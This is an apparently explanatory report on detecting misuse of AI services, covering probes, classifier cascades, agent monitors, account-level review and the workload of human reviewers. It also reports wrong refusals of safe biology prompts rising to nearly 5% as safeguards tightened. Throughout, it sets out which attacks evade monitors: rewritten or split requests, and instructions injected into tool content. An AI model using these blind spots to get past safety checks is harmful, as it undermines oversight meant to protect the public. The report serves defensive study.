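The study does offer direct evidence on shared errors. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the main classifier's scores were less closely correlated with the probe's than with the small model's. Combining the main classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the small model, although the probe used much less compute than the small model. This suggests that a company gains more from a first stage that works differently from the second than from one that is a smaller copy of it. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same data it used for the test, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and main classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific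 requests than the two separate models did.

### Long inputs and changed conditions

A probe that works on one kind of traffic may fail on another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming, so false alarms are hard to avoid. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other inputs, including attacks that another model had rewritten as stories and prompts, mostly of code, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

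| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99% | 0.5% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 36% | 2.4% |
| Probe chosen by the team | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42% | 2.6% |
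| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 21% | 2.0% |

The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. A plain average of token scores fails on long prompts, as Anthropic's team had also found. The highest moving average detects the harmful request, but in a very long prompt, harmless text has many more chances to produce a high score. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most, but it also missed harmful requests in long prompts.

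The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose combines these ideas. It uses learned weights to calculate an average within each window of ten tokens, and its score is the highest of these averages. It kept both kinds of error low on long prompts without being trained on any. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

The team also put the probe in front of a language model, with two thresholds instead of one. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and passes the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased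 the error, which again suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes. The error ranges are wide and most of them overlap, so the exact order of the settings is uncertain.

Relying on a low-compute first stage is risky when users change their approach. At the threshold for standalone use, the chosen probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. A cascade would miss fewer, because its lower threshold would send some of those prompts to the language model, but the model would never receive the lowest-scoring ones. The team's findings informed Google's use of probes in its Gemini products.

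### Screening by topic before judging harm

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents that model's safety testing, fast classifiers first determine whether a conversation concerns biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. This is easier than determining whether a request is harmful. If any classifier flags the conversation, it is sent to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to compare the response with a list of threat types. The reasoner blocks responses that fall into a high-risk type.

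A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic classifier can probably achieve high recall. It also escalates questions from biology students, doctors and vaccine researchers, so the system's precision depends on the reasoner that reviews them. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that run on the model's activations. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it can continue. A false alarm therefore delays the answer briefly.

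OpenAI also trains the model's refusals on biological topics separately from the classifiers, with the stated aim of making the safeguards less likely to share the same errors. Separate training should help, but a well-disguised request may still be hard for every layer to recognize.

For the preceding model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts by testers who attempted tasks related to new biological threats. This figure covers the safeguards as a whole, and several layers could have stopped each prompt, so it does not measure how much the topic classifier or the reasoner would miss alone.

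The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that the largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of the safe ones on the same test. Wrong refusals of safe prompts therefore rose from about 1% to nearly 5% as recall improved, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter boundary for refusal. Recall also depends strongly on the choice of test prompts, as the gap between 93.5% and 66% for the same generation of models shows.

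### Specialised filters or general models

Researchers disagree about whether a filter trained to detect misuse works better than a strong general model that is asked whether a text is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues for general models. In early 2025, CeSIA compared several specialised filters with general models on 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The general models received only an instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

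The general models did better overall than the filters. Two of the filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction. Some filters also flagged harmless requests, including one for a hot chocolate recipe, when the wording followed a familiar pattern for getting past safeguards. CeSIA concluded that these filters had learned to recognise such patterns rather than harmful content. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the makers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard designed them to detect these patterns, but a company that relied on them alone would still have missed the plainly worded questions.

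Critics in the post's comments objected to the cost of self-monitoring and to how CeSIA measured false alarms. One argued that companies already know that more computing improves detection, but that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the cost of a large service. The same commenter warned that general models often exaggerate small risks and that CeSIA's benign prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal this. The test also used only about 330 benign plain prompts, so even zero false alarms would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

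Another commenter, who had worked on a separate study, reported that general models with a few examples in their instructions beat specialised filters of similar size, even after adjusting for false alarms on harmless requests. If that result holds more widely, differences in size and false alarms cannot fully explain why general models do better.

The Gemini study partly supports each side. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tested, but their detailed results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead, with overall error of 2.0% and 2.2% against the probe's 2.5%. This specialised probe still came close to those strong general models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and it beat the smaller Flash-Lite, which had 3.7% error. But Flash missed half as many rewritten attacks as the team's chosen probe. Training for one task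 seems to transfer poorly, as it did for the small model that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code.

The best specialised checks also depend on general models. Anthropic made its stage-two classifier by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, and a probe uses what a large model has already computed about the text. The filters that did worst in CeSIA's test had much less general ability. The evidence therefore favours starting with a capable model and training it for the task, at least where a company can afford to.

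The choice of model matters most at the first stage of a cascade, which has to be cheap to run and whose misses never reach the second stage. The second stage receives so little of the traffic that a strong general model may be affordable there. CeSIA had no access to the large developers' own checks, so its results cannot establish how well those checks perform at the first stage.

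## Judging accounts and long conversations instead of single messages

Most checks in these cascades score one exchange at a time, so they can miss misuse spread across many exchanges that each look harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. One click looks the same either way, but a thousand clicks on advertisements would be strong evidence of fraud.

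Stolen login details cause a similar problem. Someone who has taken over a bank employee's account may send requests that would be routine for the bank's security team but strange for that employee. Anthropic reports that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, which requires a record of normal behaviour.

### What happens when the account becomes the case

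Suppose the invented service has 10 million accounts with ten conversations a day each, and all 1,000 harmful conversations come from 100 of those accounts. The single classifier from the earlier example flags 900 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. Grouping flags by account turns the 900 true flags into 100 cases, but it hardly reduces the number of false cases because chance errors mostly fall on different people. Also requiring at least two flags before reviewing an account helps much more.

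| Rule for reviewing an account | Harmful accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision | Hours to read all ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 100 | 99,550 | 0.1% | 166,000 |
| Two or more flags, errors fall by chance | 100 | 450 | 18% | 900 |
| Two or more flags, errors fall on the same users | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 33,500 |

The last row assumes that 20,000 users receive all the false flags, five each. The workload is then twice the 16,800 hours needed to read every flagged conversation separately, because each case is ten times as long.

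In practice, errors fall on the same users to some extent. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A person who plays the game every week could collect many flags without doing anything wrong.

Counting flags also penalises heavy users. Over 30 days, about 26% of the service's innocent users would receive at least one false flag even if errors were random. A fair rule has to be based on both the number of conversations an account had and the number flagged. The two-flag rule also fails against someone who makes one harmful request from each of many accounts, unless the company can link the accounts.

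### Adding up weak signals

Flags are only one kind of evidence about an account, and some signals are much stronger than others. A likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the share of misusers who show a signal divided by the share of innocent users who show it. If 40% of misusers and 2% of innocent users ask about a weakness in a particular company's software, the ratio is 20. Each signal changes the odds of misuse as follows:

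odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

In the invented service, 100 of 10 million accounts are harmful, so the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The next table shows how four signals with invented ratios change the odds for one account. The middle columns treat the signals as independent, and the last two adjust for the tendency of the same people to ask all three questions.

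| Signal | Ratio if independent | Chance of misuse | Ratio allowing for overlap | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a weakness in a company's software | 20 | 0.02% | 20 | 0.02% |
| Asks about remote access | 10 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.04% |
| Asks what security tools can detect | 10 | 2% | 2 | 0.08% |
| Account is less than a week old | 5 | 9.1% | 5 | 0.4% |

None of these signals would justify a review alone, but if they are independent, together they raise the chance of misuse about 9,000-fold. The signals overlap, though, because security professionals ask all three questions. Suppose 50% of misusers and 5% of innocent users ask about remote access, which gives a ratio of 10. Among innocent users who have already asked about a software weakness, perhaps 25% also ask about remote access. If the figure for misusers stays at 50%, the ratio falls to 2. The ratio for each new signal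 should therefore compare only misusers and innocent users who have already shown the earlier signals.

The error is large enough to change whether the company should review the account. If reading the account's ten conversations costs $80 and averts $1,000 of harm when the misuse is real, the review is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 8%. The account's estimated chance of misuse is above 8% if the company treats the signals as independent, but far below it otherwise.

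Some double counting is easier to spot. A user who pastes the same document into five conversations may trigger five flags, but they are mostly one piece of evidence. When two classifiers react to the same sentence, the second flag also adds little evidence, because the two tend to share false alarms, as similar stages in a cascade do.

Evidence can also lower suspicion. If verified employment at a security firm were 20 times as common among innocent users with this history as among misusers, it would reduce the probability of misuse from 9.1% to about 0.5%. A system that counts only suspicious signals will eventually flag most of its busiest users.

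### Detecting harm at the right moment

In a long conversation, it matters when a monitor flags harm as well as whether it does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors flag harm while someone can still stop it. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as email or web search. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, an outsider plants a malicious instruction in something the agent reads through a tool, such as an email. The set includes innocent transcripts for comparison and 1,644 versions of harmful ones in which the agent eventually refuses.

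Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window. The median window was ten messages long for divided requests and two for injected instructions.

The team tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general models with different instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. Each monitor scored the conversation as it unfolded, with its threshold set to wrongly flag at most 10% of innocent transcripts. The table shows results for four configurations, all run on Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B model. "In window" is the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag fell in the harm window.

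| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided requests: AUC | Recall | In window | Injected instructions: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
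| Quotes picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole conversation raised recall on divided requests from 78% to about 95% at the same limit on false alarms. The advantage held when the team mixed unrelated innocent requests in with the harmful ones, which lowered recall by at most five percentage points.

The choice between judging the whole conversation and judging the agent's current action mattered most for injected instructions. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, but in the innocent ones the agent ignores it. A monitor that judged the overall intent of the conversation reacted to the instruction in both kinds, so it did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. Even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of innocent transcripts, so no threshold was usable. Asking the monitor about the agent's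 current action instead raised its AUC to 0.99.

All the monitors had trouble timing their flags on divided requests. Even the best monitor placed its first flag within the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, and late flags made up at most 3% of cases.

A flag that comes too late cannot bring back stolen data or a payment already sent, but one that comes too early can interrupt legitimate work and gives the reviewer little evidence to judge. For example, someone collecting public information about a company's staff may be planning a fraud or preparing for a job interview. If the reviewer clears the case and the system treats it as settled, the early flag could even delay detection of later harm.

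The timing score understates how useful some of the early flags were. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive document, which their labelling rules place before the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one was baseless. Moving the start of the window four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points across five monitors. Early warning would also help human reviewers, since an agent can probably get through ten messages before a reviewer opens the case. A flag inside the window is most useful if it pauses the agent automatically.

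Other results suggest the scores are too optimistic for live use. The team chose the best thresholds using the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of well-timed flags on divided requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The 10% limit on false alarms is also far too loose for a live service. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave too many innocent transcripts the highest possible score.

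Reading whole conversations also takes a lot of computation. Over 70 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the conversation after each message processes about 35 times as much text as one that reads each message once. Having the monitor reason at length before scoring made little difference to accuracy. On Gemma, it multiplied the text the monitor wrote by 49 to 80 and raised AUC slightly, while on another model, Qwen3.6, it multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and lowered AUC slightly.

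A flag on a transcript that ends in refusal may or may not be a false alarm, depending on what the monitor is for. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models, because of earlier preparation. Monitors that judged overall intent often flagged the refusal itself, apparently because the agent's explanation confirmed that the request was harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but in account-level review a refused request is still evidence about the user, especially if the user keeps trying.

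One Gemma model wrote all the agent messages and tool results in the benchmark, and AI models marked where the window starts for divided requests. When a second model labelled 40 transcripts, it chose the same message as the original label in 67.5% of them. The benchmark treats each transcript separately, so it does not test misuse spread over several conversations or accounts. Pramod and colleagues call testing this the natural next step.

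### Summaries for reviewers

The monitor with the best timing on divided requests used two model calls. The first picked out relevant quotes from the conversation, and the second judged only those quotes and the original task. People reviewing an account need similar help, because they can't read hundreds of conversations for each case.

In the hierarchical summarization that Sumers and colleagues describe, a model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world results. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one input, from which the model writes a report on the whole pattern of use, usually for a single user. The report includes a level of harm, to help decide whether a person should see it, and cites representative interactions so that the reviewer can check its conclusions.

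The model receives a list of possible harms and instructions to report other clearly harmful behaviour. When monitoring computer use, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. An ordinary classifier trained on the listed harms might have missed these attempts. Anthropic planned to extend the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

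Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Even with a 2% failure rate, a report on 300 interactions would include about six summaries with important gaps. The rate could be higher for users who disguise what they are doing.

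The reports on whole accounts are harder to check. Reviewers read the report first, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found the reports highly reliable. This procedure is good at catching false accusations, but it would rarely reveal misuse that a report had left out, because reviewers had no reason to open the original interactions when the report looked harmless. Reading the interactions from a few randomly chosen accounts with harmless-looking reports would help measure how often reports miss misuse.

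Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns across many users instead of examining one account in depth. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and software groups similar conversations into clusters. The model then names and summarises each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

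This approach exposed a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also found coordinated requests that a search for matching text would have missed because of their format.

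Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. They asked a Claude model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. In clusters where the two measures differed, the researchers found the false alarms about CVs and games and some misses, such as translations of sexually explicit text. Because the ratings also came from a model, the comparison would miss any mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

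Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, covering all of the invented service's traffic would cost about $49,000 a day, so even a large sample would be affordable. However, Clio is poor at finding a single extreme case because it depends on groups of similar conversations. It may also give a varied cluster a label so broad that it hides a minority of harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treat its results as leads for investigation, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on clusters alone. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still describes the system as part of its research into how people use its products.

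Summaries let reviewers see months of activity in a few minutes and spare them much repetitive or distressing text. But they can omit the sarcasm, slang or fictional framing that would explain a suspicious phrase, so reviewers need access to the original conversations before punishing anyone.

### The privacy cost of a longer memory

Summarising conversations does not by itself make them private. When used for research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the resulting clusters. Anthropic switched off both protections when it used Clio to find misuse, because it needed to identify small groups and trace them to accounts. A small number of authorised staff could see those results. Hierarchical summaries have the same access rules as the original text.

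Linking conversations also requires storing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to address this problem for business customers. Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule for its most capable models, and both companies announced private monitoring systems in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

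Flagged conversations can stay on file much longer than others. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs. If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged consumer chats. When consumers delete an unflagged chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days.

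By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

These rules make a false flag harmful even if no reviewer acts on it. If the invented service kept every flagged conversation for two years, it would eventually hold about 73 million innocent conversations, given its 100,000 false flags a day. Extending storage only when a second automated check confirms the flag would reduce that number.

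Deleting conversations early can also hurt innocent users. The novelist in the opening example had six months of draft chapters that could explain an alarming question, but a 30-day record would contain only the latest of them. If scores are kept after the text is deleted, a reviewer who finds a three-year-old score can't read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right. Counting that score as fresh evidence of misuse could repeat the classifier's mistake.

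## How workload affects human reviewers

The cascade in the running example sends about 10,900 conversations a day to human reviewers. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per case and has six productive hours a day can review 36 cases, so the service needs about 300 reviewers at work each day. The single classifier flags about 100,900 conversations a day, which would require about 2,800 reviewers. If reviewers work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the company has to employ 1.4 times as many people as it needs each day, plus more to cover holidays and sick leave.

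These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each flag takes ten minutes to review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which simulates the staff needed to review hate speech, assumes that a moderator reads 100 short posts an hour, or one every 36 seconds. At that speed, 18 people could get through the cascade's flags, but they would have no time to read a long conversation, let alone an account's history. The simulation also assigns three people to each post because reviewers often disagree, and doing the same here would triple any of these staffing estimates.

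### Why busy teams fall behind

A team of 300 would have to be busy for every productive minute of the day. Cases arrive unevenly, so some have to wait when several come in together, and reviewers can't make up for it by working ahead in a quiet hour. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, random arrivals and handling times that vary randomly around an average. If S is the average handling time and ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases, then:

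average time from arrival to decision = S / (1 − ρ)

The average time to a decision is therefore 5 times the handling time at 80% utilisation, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Cases wait much less when a team shares one queue, because a case waits only when every reviewer is busy. The table shows the average time to a decision when a case takes ten minutes to read.

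| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten sharing a queue | Eighty sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes | 21 minutes |

Keeping 80 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 320 people working six hours each. Reviewing the cascade's flags would keep them busy nearly 95% of the time. Twenty more people than the minimum would therefore be enough to keep waits short, as long as flags arrived at a steady rate.

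Flags can come in bursts, for example after an attack in the news or an update that makes a classifier more sensitive. Eighty reviewers can read 480 cases an hour. If they are normally 95% busy and arrivals double for two hours, they build up a backlog of 864 cases, which takes another 36 hours to clear. If they are normally 80% busy, they clear the backlog from the same surge in six hours. The delay matters because a review can often prevent less harm the longer a case waits.

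A priority queue speeds up urgent cases and delays the others only slightly, provided that few cases count as urgent. Suppose one reviewer is busy 95% of the time and a tenth of the cases are urgent. Reading the urgent cases first cuts their average time to a decision from 200 minutes to about 20 and raises the average for the rest to about 220. If half of all cases are urgent, the average for the other half rises to more than six hours.

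### Rare misuse is easier to miss

Even a reviewer with enough time will miss some misuse, and may miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported it in 2005, in an experiment where people searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result in 2007 (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*) with 20 people who looked for tools among other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

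In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| Experiment | Missed when half of the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of images) |
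| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were later found by all six readers in the laboratory. But the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

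In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in the rare-target condition. The share of real misuse in the reviewers' queue is similar, at about 8% after the cascade and 0.9% after the single classifier. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other objects, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one, much as a company might raise a classifier's threshold. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

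How often each type of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly sees fraud could still miss a rare attempt to plan a poisoning.

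Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often, and not every study finds this effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that their participants often noticed the target but answered too quickly, which is why a correction key helped. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that corrections did not help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people during a search whether they were thinking about something else, and attributed most of the effect to mind wandering. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

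It is also uncertain how far the results apply to conversations. Participants in these experiments typically spent seconds on an image, while a misuse reviewer may spend ten minutes on a case and has to interpret it as well as search it. Caruso and colleagues describe an opposite effect in classification tasks without feedback, where people broaden a category as examples become rarer. A reviewer who seldom sees a real threat might start to treat angry remarks as threats. Low precision could therefore make reviewers miss a dangerous passage in a long conversation and be too quick to judge an ambiguous conversation as misuse.

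### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many false or unimportant ones. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from Vectra AI, a security vendor, on teams that watch company networks for intrusions. These teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. In hospitals, 85% to 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and staff respond measurably more slowly to real events as a result.

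*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions. One medical centre introduced a system that produced 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, about the same as the share of false flags from the cascade. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

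High override rates do not prove that people have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override can be a justified clinical decision. Someone who overrode exactly the 92% of alerts that were insignificant would have made no mistakes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British hospital study that comes closer to measuring fatigue. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time.

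*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) offers a more direct measure, defining the loss of decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time. An AI company could calculate this for its own reviewers if it knew the right answer to some of their cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. A reviewer with this bias might confirm a high-scoring flag despite innocent context, or skip part of a conversation because a classifier cleared it. A tired reviewer might instead dismiss a real case as another false alarm.

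In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A review tool that lets reviewers clear a case with one click but requires a written justification for a ban might similarly lead them to clear more cases.

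A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's definitions. Reviewers who apply a long misuse policy need to make this second kind of judgement. Everyone in the experiment saw the supposed AI's answers, so it did not measure how well the same people would have done without them.

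Seeing an AI agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. The numbers are small, but participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Many participants were also highly confident after missing a defect, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of review quality.

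### How often reviewers disagree

Reviewers sometimes disagree because a case is hard to judge, not because they are inattentive. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from volunteer moderators of 24 Reddit communities. The moderators disputed one case in seven, often where a user's intent was unclear, and almost half of the disputes involved an automated decision. If paid reviewers disputed the same share of the cascade's flags, about 1,550 cases a day would need another opinion, which would take 43 more reviewers.

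Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts from Facebook. Kappa was 0.37 when they gave personal opinions and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written rules. The rules seem to have helped, but they left much room for interpretation. The hate speech simulation reports a similar kappa of 0.50 for its annotators.

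*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports agreement of 0.61 (kappa) among researchers who labelled individual messages from chatbot conversations, with the three preceding messages as context. Two of the researchers also checked every message that an AI annotator had labelled as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 labels for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Their review removed many false alarms, although another pair might have judged some messages differently.

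Agreement also depends on the type of misuse. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judged the intent behind the same conversations. They were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime and 43 for harassment. Three AI models were not unanimous on 84 and 38, respectively. The models were more consistent, but they could have shared the same mistakes. Part of the human disagreement arose because annotators tended to file a conversation under one category when several applied.

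When a company estimates precision from a sample of flags, the result depends partly on how its reviewers interpret the policy. For non-violent crime, a different reviewer could change the estimate considerably.

### What might improve reviewers' decisions

Planting known cases in the queue makes misuse seem less rare to reviewers. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of bags and alerts the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the method with students who looked for rare letters. In one experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, planting one letter did not improve detection of a second letter that the researchers never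 planted. Planted fraud cases may therefore do little to help reviewers spot plans for violence, and companies can't plant types of misuse they haven't thought of.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planting cases with having two people screen every image, keeping the total workload equal. Planting increased both detections and false alarms, but there was no clear evidence that it made people better at telling targets from non-targets. Each of the two experiments had only 14 initial screeners, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

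To make misuse appear more common by raising its share of the cascade's queue from 8% to 25%, the company would have to plant about 2,500 cases a day, which would occupy about 70 reviewers. Measuring reviewers' recall takes far fewer planted cases. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their recall on similar cases is probably between 71% and 87%. Spreading the planted cases over a shift would also show whether accuracy falls as the shift goes on.

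A second review, like a second automated check, helps most when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Detection improved only when searchers had short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues note that a later study found a benefit from double reading, so the evidence is mixed.

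Reading every case twice would also double the staff to 600. Getting a second opinion only before a ban takes much less work, but it can only correct false accusations. Finding missed misuse requires a second reviewer to check a sample of cleared cases, ideally without seeing the first decision or the machine's. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same machine suggestion.

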